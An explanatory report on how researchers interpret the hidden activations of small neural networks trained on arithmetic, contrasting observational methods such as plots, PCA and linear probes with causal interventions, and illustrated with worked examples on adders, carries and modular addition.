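# Observational and causal methods for interpreting the hidden activations of small networks trained on arithmetic

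## What is the difference between observing a network and intervening on it?

A neural network is a program that computes by passing numbers through layers of simple elements, and it learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Interpretability is the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Much of its groundwork uses small networks that do arithmetic, because anyone can check the answers and write down several methods for reaching them. Researchers can observe such a network by recording the numbers inside it while it works and looking for patterns in them. They can also intervene on it by changing one of those numbers partway through a calculation, letting the rest of the network run, and seeing what it outputs. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same part of a network, and a network with three hidden units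 is enough to show why.

### Units, layers and the residual stream

A network's simple elements are called units, neurons or nodes. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and usually passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the unit's activation. "Activation" can also mean the whole list, or vector, of numbers that a group of units holds at one moment. The first layer holds the input and the last holds the output. The layers in between are called "hidden" only because a user never sees them.

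The University of Virginia's *Neural Networks* explains that weights begin as random guesses and that training improves them. A training program gives the network examples, measures how far each output is from the correct one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many such steps the weights stay fixed, but the activations still change with each input. This procedure doesn't assign meanings to hidden units, so a network can learn to add correctly without anyone knowing what a particular unit represents.

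Much of the work on arithmetic uses the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A transformer receives its input as a row of tokens, each with its own position. If every digit and symbol is a token, 45+46= makes six tokens in six positions. At every position the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream. The stream starts as an embedding, a learned vector for the token at that position, and every layer then adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give a general formula, which for a transformer of two layers comes to

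h₂ = h₀ + A₁ + M₁ + A₂ + M₂

Here h₀ is the embedding, h₂ is the state of the stream after the second layer, and A and M are the contributions of the two components in each layer. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step that many transformers include.)

A stands for attention, which moves information between positions. For each position, an attention head compares a vector computed there (the query) with a vector from each position it draws on (the key). It turns the matches into weights that add up to one and takes the weighted average of a third set of vectors (the values). M stands for the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of ordinary units that works on each position separately. To get the last digit of 45+46=, attention must first bring the 5 and the 6 together at one position, where an MLP can act on the pair.

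### The arithmetic tasks

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, break the addition of long numbers into a few quantities per column. These include the digit sum modulo 10 (the last digit of the column's sum) and the carry, which is 1 if the two digits add up to 10 or more and 0 otherwise. Columns that add up to exactly 9 make the task hard because they pass on a carry only if they receive one. In 555+448=1003, the carry from the right-hand column, 5+8, passes through two columns that each add up to 9. That carry determines the first digit of the answer, which the network has to produce before the others. Quirke and colleagues trained transformers of two or three layers on such sums. Five-digit numbers allow ten billion addition questions, far too many for a network with about ten million parameters to memorise.

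Modular addition adds two numbers, divides the sum by a fixed number and keeps the remainder, like adding hours on a clock. It has no carries. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses 113 as the fixed number, so 100 plus 20 makes 7. Each whole number is a single token, and the input has the form "a b =". Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it came to answer the rest almost without error. The network has one layer, a residual stream 128 numbers wide, four attention heads and 512 hidden units in its MLP.

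Multiplying long numbers involves multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other and adding these partial products column by column in a running sum. For 12×34, the units column is 2×4=8, the tens column is 1×4+2×3=10, and the hundreds column is 1×3=3 plus the carried 1, which gives 408. Because the digits in a pair can be far apart, the network has to combine distant tokens. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) reports partial products inside a transformer that had learned to multiply, and shows that extra training on the running sum lets a transformer learn the task.

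Carries, remainders and partial products have exact definitions, so the question "Does this network compute the carry?" has a definite answer once researchers decide what counts as evidence.

### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl built a theory of causation on the difference between seeing and doing. Someone who sees wet grass should think it more likely that it rained, but someone who wets the grass with a hose learns nothing about whether it rained. In *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, Pearl (2009) writes the first case as P(rain | wet) and the second as P(rain | do(wet)), which equals P(rain).

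Pearl describes an intervention, or "do", as surgery on equations. It removes the equation that normally sets a variable, puts a constant in its place, and solves the other equations as before. In one of his examples, a multiplier, Y = 2X, feeds an adder, Z = Y + 1. Forcing Y to 0 makes Z equal 1, whatever X is. The same two equations also hold for a device wired the other way round, in which Z sets Y and Y sets X. There, forcing Y to 0 makes X equal 0 and leaves Z unchanged. Without an intervention, measurements of X, Y and Z obey the same equations in both devices. Pearl counts Y as a cause of Z if manipulating Y can change Z, so Y causes Z only in the first device.

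Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that observational data almost always leave this kind of ambiguity about interventions, unless we have some prior knowledge of the mechanism. In one of their examples, an observer learns only the sum and difference of two dice. If the observer sees a sum of 2, both dice must show 1, so the difference is 0. If someone instead sets the reported sum to 2 regardless of what the dice show, the probability that the difference is 0 is still 1/6, because changing the reported sum has no effect on the difference.

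In most sciences, it is hard to move from observing a system to intervening on it. Researchers cannot ethically make people smoke for an experiment, and, as *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* points out, nobody can take a patient who had a drug and run the same patient again without it. Researchers studying a neural network face neither problem. They can record every activation, overwrite any of them, and repeat the same input with a single number changed. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a small network as a chain of fixed functions, from the input through two hidden layers to the output, with no randomness, so the input and the intervention together determine every later activation. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) calls networks "completely closed and controlled systems" for this reason, and adds that the usual trouble with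 unobserved variables does not arise.

Even with full access to a network, one can trace every operation and still have no account of it in terms that a person would recognise. A post from the Stanford AI Lab on the same line of research describes this as something of a paradox. Millière and Buckner make a similar point in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. Writing a language model out as one giant mathematical function would describe it completely, but the description would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular case. The difficulty is finding a simpler description and showing that it is true of the network.

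### An adder with three hidden units

Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Their network adds three whole numbers i, j and k, each from 0 to 9. It has one hidden layer of three units, which simply add up their weighted inputs.

| Hidden unit | Weights on i, j, k | Activation | Weight to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1, 0 | i+j | 0 |
| Second | 1, 1, 1 | i+j+k | 1 |
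| Third | 0, 0, 1 | k | 0 |

On the input (1, 2, 4) the hidden units hold 3, 7 and 4, and the output is 0×3 + 1×7 + 0×4 = 7.

Suppose that someone records the hidden units on all 1,000 possible inputs but never looks at the weights. The first unit always equals i+j, and the third always equals k. A probe, a simple model that predicts a quantity from recorded activations, would score perfectly on both by copying the activation. The first unit also follows the output closely, with a correlation of about 0.82 when all inputs are equally likely. From these records, someone could wrongly conclude that the network adds i and j, keeps k aside, and then adds the two, as a person might, because that account fits every record.

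A few interventions show this. Setting the first unit to 0 on the input (1, 2, 4) leaves the output at 7. Setting it to 50 would too, because the output layer multiplies that unit's value by zero. Changing the third unit also has no effect, but setting the second unit to 0 drops the output to 0. The network computes the whole sum in one step, and the two units that look like steps of a longer method contribute nothing to the output.

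A second network has the same hidden layer but output weights of 1, 0 and 1, so it adds the first unit to the third and ignores the second. This network was added for this report and does not come from Geiger and colleagues. The account that failed for the original network is correct for this one.

The twins have the same hidden activations on every input, since the weights into the hidden layer are the same. They also have the same outputs, because i+j plus k always equals i+j+k. A plot, a correlation or a probe would receive identical numbers from both networks and return identical results. More data would not help, and neither would a cleverer analysis of the same recordings. Interventions on the input (1, 2, 4) separate them at once:

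| Change during the run | Output of the original | Output of the twin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| First unit set to 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Second unit set to 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Third unit set to 0 | 7 | 3 |

Any one of the three changes would be enough to tell the two networks apart. In every undisturbed run, the second unit equals the first plus the third, so "output the second unit" and "add the first and the third" give the same numbers. Overwriting one unit with a different value breaks that equality, and the two descriptions then predict different outputs. Setting the first unit to 0 has no effect on the ten inputs where i and j are both 0, because the unit already holds 0 in both networks.

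Reading the output weights would also tell the twins apart, and is easier in a network of this size. But in the modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues, each of the 512 hidden units in the MLP has 128 incoming weights, more than 65,000 in all, and few people could say what those compute by looking at them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) offers a physical parallel to the twins, in which two iron filings, one magnetised, look alike and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference.

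### Present or used

Anyone who makes a claim about a quantity inside a network needs to check whether it is decodable and whether it is causally used. A quantity is decodable if a probe could recover it from the activations, and causally used if changing it inside the network changes the output in the way the proposed account predicts. In the original adder, i+j is decodable from the first unit, but the output doesn't depend on that unit. In the twin, i+j is both decodable and used. On the input (1, 2, 4), raising the twin's first unit from 3 to 5 raises the output from 7 to 9, as it should if the network adds k to whatever the first unit holds.

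*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) warns that methods such as probes and visualisations can reveal structure without establishing a mechanism. Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction. A correlation between a layer's activations and a quantity supports the claim that the quantity can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. A successful intervention supports the claim that changing the activation changes the output under the tested conditions. It does not by itself show that the activation belongs to the only mechanism at work, or that the result will hold on other inputs.

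## Why are the activations of a small arithmetic network hard to read?

A small arithmetic network has so few possible inputs that researchers can run it on all of them. In the modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues, recording the MLP's hidden units at the answer position for every input produces about 6.5 million numbers, which fit easily on a laptop. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) isolated the part of a two-layer transformer that adds modulo 59 and ran it on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. It got all but two right, an accuracy of 99.94%. For a large language model, a figure like that would have to be estimated from a sample of inputs.

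The difficulty starts when someone opens the complete record and tries to work out what the numbers stand for.

### Coordinates with no fixed meaning

Suppose that a residual stream is only two numbers wide and holds the digits of a sum, (3, 4). The next layer reads it with weights of 1 and 1 and gets 7. Now rotate the stream by about 53 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b). The pair (3, 4) turns into (−1.4, 4.8). Rotating the next layer's weights by the same angle changes them from (1, 1) to (−0.2, 1.4), and the layer then gets

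(−1.4)×(−0.2) + 4.8×1.4 = 0.28 + 6.72 = 7

The same holds for every pair of digits, so the network's behaviour hasn't changed. But the first coordinate now also depends on the second digit, so its plot against the first digit, which used to be a straight line, shows ten different values for each first digit.

*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) writes the rule for a transformer as (hQ)(QᵀW) = hW. Here h is the residual stream, Q is a rotation, W is any weight matrix that reads the stream, and Qᵀ reverses the rotation. The only obstacle is normalization, which rescales the stream before a layer reads it, and Exoo and colleagues left it out of their network.

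Separate training runs end up with different rotations. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained several copies of a transformer with 104,448 parameters to keep track of nested brackets. A tool fitted to reconstruct one copy's stream did worse on another copy than predicting the average. After McCann corrected for a single rotation between the two copies, estimated from one batch of activations, the tool accounted for 97% to 99% of the variance. The task isn't arithmetic, but the argument about rotations doesn't depend on the task.

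Some coordinates do stand out in practice, though that alone doesn't show what they represent. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that in a typical layer of a language model with 200 million parameters, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. When they simplified the model's normalization and rotated the trained weights, the model performed almost exactly as before, so its performance didn't depend on those particular axes. They tentatively attributed the extreme values to Adam, a training procedure that adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so gives the stored coordinates a special role. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation with a model of 12 million parameters that showed no favoured axes after training with plain stochastic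 gradient descent.

Hidden units with a ReLU, the function that turns negative totals into zero, have much less of this freedom. If two units have totals of 3 and −4, the ReLU gives (3, 0). If we first rotate (3, −4) as above, we get (5, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −4) instead of (3, 0).

Two kinds of change to the hidden units of a ReLU layer leave the network's output the same. We can reorder the units along with their outgoing weights. We can also multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. If that number is 2, an input of 3 to the ReLU becomes 6, and halving the outgoing weights cancels the doubling. A negative number doesn't work, because the 3 would become negative and the ReLU would output 0. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and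 their Internal Representations* that these changes, alone or combined, are the only invertible linear changes that a ReLU layer allows. A layer with no activation function allows any invertible linear change. Godfrey and colleagues also found that single units in image networks were easier to interpret than random mixtures of units, but only where a ReLU followed. It therefore makes more sense to plot the hidden units of an MLP one by one than to plot the coordinates of the residual stream that way.

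### Numbers as angles

In networks that learn modular addition, a unit's activation usually rises and falls in waves as the number it represents increases. If it rose steadily instead, plotting single units would be enough to interpret the activations.

The last digit of a sum starts again at 0 after 9, so a circle suits it better than a line. Put digit d at an angle of 36d degrees, and adding becomes turning. The digit 7 sits at 252 degrees and 5 at 180 degrees. Together they make 432 degrees, or 72 degrees after a full turn, which is the place of 2, the last digit of 12. Nanda and colleagues traced a complete algorithm built on this kind of encoding. A network can store a place on the circle as two numbers, the cosine and the sine of the angle:

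| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 1 | 0.809 | 0.309 | −0.309 | −0.809 | −1 | −0.809 | −0.309 | 0.309 | 0.809 |
| Sine | 0 | 0.588 | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.588 | 0 | −0.588 | −0.951 | −0.951 | −0.588 |

A unit that encodes only the cosine has the same activation, −0.309, for 3 and 7. Its activation takes six distinct values across the ten digits and has a correlation of about −0.25 with the digit. Someone who judged the unit by that correlation would probably discard it, although the cosine and sine together identify every digit.

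The points can also go round the circle more than once. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) gives the general form, in which a number *a*, out of *n* possible values, sits at an angle of 360 × *f* × *a*/*n* degrees. The frequency *f* is the number of full turns the points make as *a* runs through all *n* values.

Exoo and colleagues found that each MLP unit's value before the ReLU closely matched the sum of a cosine wave in the first number, a, and another in the second, b. For digits and a frequency of 1, the simplest such unit computes cos(36a) + cos(36b), with the angles in degrees. Its plot over a 10-by-10 grid of inputs has a valley around (5, 5) that rises towards the corners. Higher frequencies give a regular pattern of many hills and valleys. The height at a single point doesn't identify the inputs or their sum. For example, the pairs (3, 3), (3, 7) and (7, 7)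 all give −0.618, though their sums end in 6, 0 and 4.

A high-frequency wave is hard to recognise even in a list of numbers that follows it exactly. For addition modulo 23 and a frequency of 9, each step along the list advances the angle by about 141 degrees, and the first six cosines are 1.00, −0.78, 0.20, 0.46, −0.92 and 0.96. A Fourier transform finds the pattern by comparing the list with waves of every frequency. For each frequency, it multiplies the list, entry by entry, by a cosine wave and adds up the products, then does the same with a sine wave. The cosine row in the table gives 5 with the cosine wave of frequency 1 and 0 with every other wave, so the transform reduces ten irregular-looking numbers to one frequency and one size.

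*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) examines a network with 512 ReLU units that had learned addition modulo 23. The weights into each unit, one for each number from 0 to 22, followed a single cosine wave almost perfectly. Together, the units covered all 11 possible frequencies.

The Fourier transform only helps if the numbers are in the right order. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a transformer on multiplication modulo 113. Earlier researchers had reported that networks need every frequency for this task. With the inputs in their usual order, none of the 512 hidden units had more than 85% of its Fourier energy at one frequency. After Nguyen reordered the inputs, 496 did.

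The new order comes from powers. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and then they repeat. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add their places in that list (counting from 0), 2 and 3, and look up place 5. It holds 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. A number's place in the list is called its discrete logarithm, and replacing every number with its discrete logarithm turns multiplication into addition. Nguyen's units formed regular waves in the new order but looked like noise in the old one. An analyst who didn't think of reordering the numbers could easily have concluded that the network had no simple method.

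In networks that handle ordinary multi-digit numbers, the activations form a mixture of shapes. In the final layer of the multiplication network in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, the ten digits form the corners of a pentagonal prism. One direction separates even digits from odd ones, and the other two place digit d at an angle of 72d degrees, so 3 and 8 share an angle and differ only in parity. An otherwise similar network that had failed to learn the task showed no obvious pattern. In another small multiplication network, described in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), the carry values lie along a ring.

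Carries can also split the activations for a single digit into several groups. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, examined Qwen3-4B, a much larger pretrained language model, while it added three ten-digit numbers. The activations formed one cluster for each output digit, and each cluster contained separate strands for an incoming carry of 0, 1 or 2. Along the strands, the activations varied smoothly with a fractional version of the carry. In 123+392+136, for instance, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the hundreds column receives 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The actual carry is the whole part, 1. Someone looking only for a variable that jumps from 0 to 1 to 2 would miss this gradual change. The result comes from plots and probes on one large model, so it doesn't show that small trained adders store carries the same way.

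### Several quantities in one unit, one quantity in many

A unit may also respond to more than one thing. A "feature" is a quantity that a network represents, such as a carry, and researchers usually picture each feature as a direction in activation space. Features in perpendicular directions don't interfere with one another, but a space has only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. In superposition, a network represents more features than that, so their directions must overlap.

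*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example in which two units represent three colours. Red is the direction (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.866) and blue is (−0.5, −0.866). The reading for a colour is the sum of the two activations, each multiplied by the corresponding number in that colour's direction. If only red is present, the activations are (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for red and −0.5 for each of the others. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, so all three answers are correct. If red and green are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.866), and the readings after the ReLU are 0 for blue and 0.5 for red and green, half the correct value. With all three present, the activations are (0, 0), so every reading is 0. The arrangement works well only if the colours rarely appear together.

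Each colour affects the first unit, so the unit has no single meaning. A linear probe can also underestimate what a unit contains. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses two features stored in one dimension. Suppose a unit holds x − y, where x and y are usually 0 and never negative. If the two are rarely active together, a ReLU recovers x almost perfectly, because a positive value almost always comes from x. A linear readout, however, can explain at most half the variance of x.

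Shi and colleagues point out that a unit responding to several features doesn't by itself prove superposition. In the rotated residual stream above, both coordinates depended on both digits, yet the digits had perpendicular directions and didn't interfere.

It isn't obvious how much superposition an arithmetic network needs. Features that are often active interfere often, and a carry is one such feature when the digits are random, since 45 of the 100 possible digit pairs in a column produce one. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, the weights from the MLP to the output work mainly through ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. The MLP has 512 units, far more than ten quantities require.

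That network has the opposite problem, because each quantity is spread over many units. A ReLU makes some spreading necessary. If one unit holds the cosine of the digit's angle after a ReLU, its activation is 0 for 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. A second unit can hold the negative half of the wave, so that its activation for the digit 3 is 0.309. Subtracting the second unit from the first restores the full cosine. In practice, the network uses many more units. He et al. found that any one unit gives a noisy signal about the answer, and that many units with the same frequency but differently shifted waves cancel one another's noise. A unit therefore may not make much sense on its own, even when it carries only one frequency. Training also doesn't guarantee one frequency per unit. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that a network with a single hidden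 unit can settle on a mixture of frequencies.

Overlap is also a problem when reading the weights instead of the activations. In the example with colours, a layer that writes red and a later layer that reads green have an effective connection of −0.5, even if red and green are unrelated. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for such accidental connections in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Its 4,096 word pieces share a residual stream only 256 numbers wide. The strongest direct connection from the piece "IN" favours "utions" as the next piece, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. The connection can only make predictions worse, though other parts of the network usually outweigh it.

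Turner and colleagues rewrote the network as about 331 million effective connections and ranked them by how much each one changed the output. Removing the bottom 70% raised the prediction error, which was roughly 3.3 nats at the end of training, by only 0.01 nats. A large weight is therefore poor evidence of a useful connection. The network was a language model, and accidental connections may be rarer in an arithmetic network with fewer features to fit in. Measuring whether a connection helps or harms takes so much computing that, even in this small model, Turner and colleagues could measure only a sample of the connections.

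### The same answers from different activations

Two networks can give the same answers even when their hidden activations differ by much more than a rotation. For example, a network without ReLUs can add two digits, a and b, using hidden activations (a, b) with output weights of 1 and 1, or hidden activations (a+b, 0) with output weights of 1 and 0.

Representational similarity analysis, a common way of comparing networks, ignores individual units and compares the hidden vectors that different inputs produce. One measure of similarity is the dot product. For the sums 1+0 and 0+1, the first network has the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a similarity of 0. The second has (1, 0) both times, with a similarity of 1. The analysis therefore makes the networks look different, although they compute the same function. It can also make networks that compute different functions look the same. If we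 change the first network's output weights to 1 and −1, it subtracts instead of adding, but its hidden activations don't change.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) characterizes all two-layer linear networks that reach the lowest possible error on a task. For most of these solutions, the task barely constrains the hidden activations. In one example, the network linked items to their places in a hierarchy, and Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged the items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant while keeping the outputs correct. The task determines the similarities between hidden vectors only if the network also minimizes either the squared weights of both layers or the squared hidden activations plus the squared output weights. The adder with (a+b, 0) is close to this kind of solution because it discards the difference between a and b,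 which the output doesn't need.

Networks that compute the same function can have different hidden activations, and this affects several standard methods of comparing them. Braun and colleagues let networks drift at random among solutions to the same task and compared their hidden layers along the way. When the hidden layer was unconstrained, similarity scores varied unpredictably although the function stayed the same. How well one network's activations predicted another's depended mainly on the type of solution, and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function. A linear decoder trained at the start of the drift soon failed, even though the outputs hadn't changed.

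Robustness to noise in the weights removes this freedom, but good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. An error in an output weight changes the output more when the activation it multiplies is large, and an error in an incoming weight changes it more when the output weight that follows is large. The networks that best tolerate these errors therefore have small activations and small output weights, and in these networks the task determines how similar the hidden vectors are to one another.

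ReLU networks have less freedom, but still a lot. Braun and colleagues trained one with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then reshaped its hidden activations into a picture of two elephants without changing any of its predicted labels on the training images. Duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies preserves the output exactly on every input, as does adding a unit with any incoming weights and an outgoing weight of zero. The first and third units of the three-unit adder each had an outgoing weight of zero.

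These results show which solutions exist, but not which ones training finds. Braun and colleagues note that ordinary training may favour solutions with small weights, which would make arbitrary hidden layers less common in practice. Nguyen trained the multiplication network with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, using the same settings as Nanda and colleagues. That penalty may partly explain why both networks learned such regular waves, but Braun and colleagues didn't test their account on arithmetic.

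## What can plots and probes establish?

Every observational method starts from a table of recorded activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. A network that adds two digits, a and b, has 100 possible inputs, so the table for a layer of 512 units has 100 rows and 512 columns. The methods differ in what they do with the table. The carry is a good test case because we can work out exactly how each method would score it.

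### Looking at one unit

An activation plot shows one column of the table on a grid, with a along one side and b along the other. The plot makes it easy to tell a unit that holds the carry from one that holds only a. The carry unit is 1 in a triangular corner of 45 squares and 0 in the other 55. The unit that holds only a produces ten stripes, because its activation doesn't change with b.

A plot that covers every input can prove that a unit lacks some information. The striped unit has the same activation for (3, 6) and (3, 7), but only the second pair produces a carry, so no later layer could get the carry from that unit alone. A plot can't prove that the network uses the information a unit does carry. A unit with a perfect triangle might have no effect on the output, like the two idle units in the three-number adder.

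Computing a correlation is quicker than looking at 512 plots. It takes one column and a chosen variable, and returns a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the two follow a straight line. The unit that holds only a has a correlation of 0.58 with the carry. For a given a, a of the ten values of b produce a carry (if a is 3, they are 7, 8 and 9), so the average of a times the carry is the average of a²/10, which is 2.85. Subtracting the product of the two averages, 4.5 × 0.45 = 2.025, gives a covariance of 0.825. The correlation is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, 2.872 and 0.497.

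| What the unit holds | Correlation with the carry | Carries predicted correctly by the best single threshold |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.58 | 75% |
| a+b | 0.82 | 100% |
| The carry | 1.00 | 100% |

This unit contains no information about b, yet its correlation of 0.58 would stand out in most searches. Its 75% accuracy is less impressive given that always guessing "no carry" is right 55% of the time.

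Testing many units also produces false positives. If 512 units have nothing to do with the carry and someone tests each on a sample of inputs at the usual 5% level, about 26 will pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning experiment that found "responses" to photographs in a dead fish because the analysis didn't correct for the number of tests. The paper deliberately repeats the mistake on a language model with random weights and finds some nominally significant correlations between its activations and the sentiment of film reviews.

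### Summarising a whole layer

Principal component analysis (PCA) doesn't require researchers to choose a variable. It treats each row of the table as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. The first component is the direction in which the points vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. PCA also gives each component's share of the total variance, and researchers usually plot the points along the first two components.

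Suppose a layer has three units. The first holds a, the second holds b, and the third holds 1 if a + b is odd and 0 if it is even. Their variances are 8.25, 8.25 and 0.25. The top two principal components capture a and b and account for 98.5% of the variance, so a plot of them is a 10-by-10 grid that doesn't show the third unit. The next layer could still depend on the third unit alone, since a large outgoing weight can compensate for a small activation.

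A plot of a network's top principal components can show almost no sign of a feature the network has learned to compute, as Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained a four-layer network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. One output had to copy a single input, and another had to give the sum of four other inputs modulo 2. The network learned both tasks perfectly, including on new lists. A plot of the last hidden layer's top two principal components showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the copied input, and almost no sign of the sum. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network still copied perfectly but got the sums right no more often than chance. The sums improved only when they kept at least four components.

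A follow-up by the same group, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the copied input accounts for over 50% of the variance and the sum for about 5%. The sum signal mattered despite its small share. In the 2024 experiments, shifting the activations along the direction for the sum flipped the network's answers about the sum without changing the copying. Flipping those answers took a smaller shift than flipping the copied value.

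The gap arises partly because networks learn simple quantities earlier. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the sums first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. A complicated quantity can also have several different encodings, which spread its variance over more directions. The gap disappeared when they both trained on the sums first and counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs. Rare features also accounted for less variance than common ones of the same difficulty. A carry that crosses several columns is rare in random sums, so it might be easy to miss in a PCA plot, though they didn't test addition.

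The bias toward easier features isn't universal. Networks trained with the Adam optimizer and moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training, represented the harder feature slightly more strongly. In one experiment, a family of image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn.

Representational similarity analysis has the same weakness. For 100 inputs, it compares all 4,950 pairs in a similarity matrix. Rotating the activations doesn't change the distances, which is an advantage in a residual stream. But in the three-unit layer above, the matrix mostly reflects a and b rather than the parity of their sum. The inputs (0, 0) and (9, 9) are 12.7 apart although both sums are even, while (0, 0) and (0, 1) are only 1.4 apart although one sum is odd. Lampinen and colleagues found that two networks that both computed sums modulo 2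 could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple features. Using the angle between vectors instead of the distance gave similar results.

### Fitting a linear probe

A linear probe searches the whole layer for one chosen quantity, however little variance it has. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. For the carry, the procedure has four steps:

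1. Run the trained network on many inputs, record one layer's activations, and label each row with the correct carry. The network's own weights stay fixed.
2. Split the rows into a fitting set and a test set.
3. Fit the probe on the first set. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and answers "carry" if the total is positive. The fitting program adjusts the weights and the constant to reduce the errors.
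4. Score the probe on the test set, and compare the result with the score from guessing.

For a quantity with more than two values, such as a digit, the probe computes one total for each value and picks the largest.

Splitting the inputs into training and test sets matters especially in small arithmetic tasks, where a layer often has more units than there are inputs. A linear probe with 512 activations as input can often fit any labels for 100 pairs of digits, even meaningless ones. Only its score on pairs left out of training shows whether it learned a rule.

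### A perfect score without a computed carry

A probe can detect carries from the raw digits alone, without any network. With weights of 1 and 1 and a constant of −9.5, it computes a + b − 9.5, which is at least 0.5 when there is a carry and at most −0.5 when there isn't. The probe therefore classifies all 100 pairs correctly by doing the addition itself.

A linear probe can predict carries perfectly from a transformer's activations at one position even if the network never computes a carry. Each digit has its own embedding, and as long as none of the ten embeddings is a linear combination of the others, a probe's weights can map each embedding to its digit's value. If an attention head averages the embeddings of a and b at that position, the same weights give half of a+b. The probe can then predict a carry whenever this value is at least 5.

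The same is true of longer sums. In 555+448, the carry into the hundreds column depends on whether 55+48 is at least 100, which is again a threshold on a weighted sum of the raw digits, with a weight of 10 for the tens and 1 for the units. This covers carries that pass through a column that adds up to 9, although the probe may need more data to find precise enough weights.

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports results from probes for carries in a language model adding three-digit numbers. Half of the examples had a carry, so guessing would score 50%. Accuracy began to climb at about layer 14 and was close to 100% by layer 19. The model may have computed the carries in those layers, or it may only have brought the digits together where the probe could add them. The accuracy curve is consistent with both explanations. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in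 Language Models* (2026), which also probes for carries, treats success only as evidence that the carry is recoverable.

The last digit of the sum is a better target. A linear probe scores each possible answer by adding a contribution from a to a contribution from b. The pairs (0, 0) and (5, 5) have sums ending in 0, and (0, 5) and (5, 0) have sums ending in 5. Both sets contain the same digits in the same places, so any answer's total score is the same for both sets. This means the answer 0 can't score higher than 5 on both pairs in the first set and lower on both pairs in the second, so no linear probe on the raw digits or their embeddings can get the last digit right every time. If a probe on a later layer can, the network has changed the form of the information between the input and that layer.

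A probe may also score well on one quantity by picking up a related one. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) tested 1,620 candidate cases in three language models doing arithmetic and found 89% decodable. The directions for different quantities often overlapped more than expected by chance, partly because the quantities are functions of the same digits.

### Controls for probes

The most direct way to check a probe's result for the carry is to run the same probe on the raw inputs. If it does as well there as on the hidden layer, the hidden layer's score is no evidence that the network computed anything. The inputs should be in the form the network receives. A linear probe can't predict whether a digit is odd from its numerical value, because odd and even digits alternate, but it can easily do so if each of the ten digits has its own embedding. If the network receives embeddings,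 comparing its hidden layer with the plain numbers would therefore wrongly suggest that the network had worked out which digits are odd.

If a probe fails on the raw inputs but succeeds on the hidden layer, training may not be the reason, because random weights followed by a ReLU already create many new combinations of the inputs. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the error fell from 8% on the input to 2% in the random layers, with the biggest drop at the first ReLU. Repeating the probe on a network with the same design and random weights shows how much of the score comes from the design alone. *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) compares a transformer trained on arithmetic with both its raw inputs and a random-weight network.

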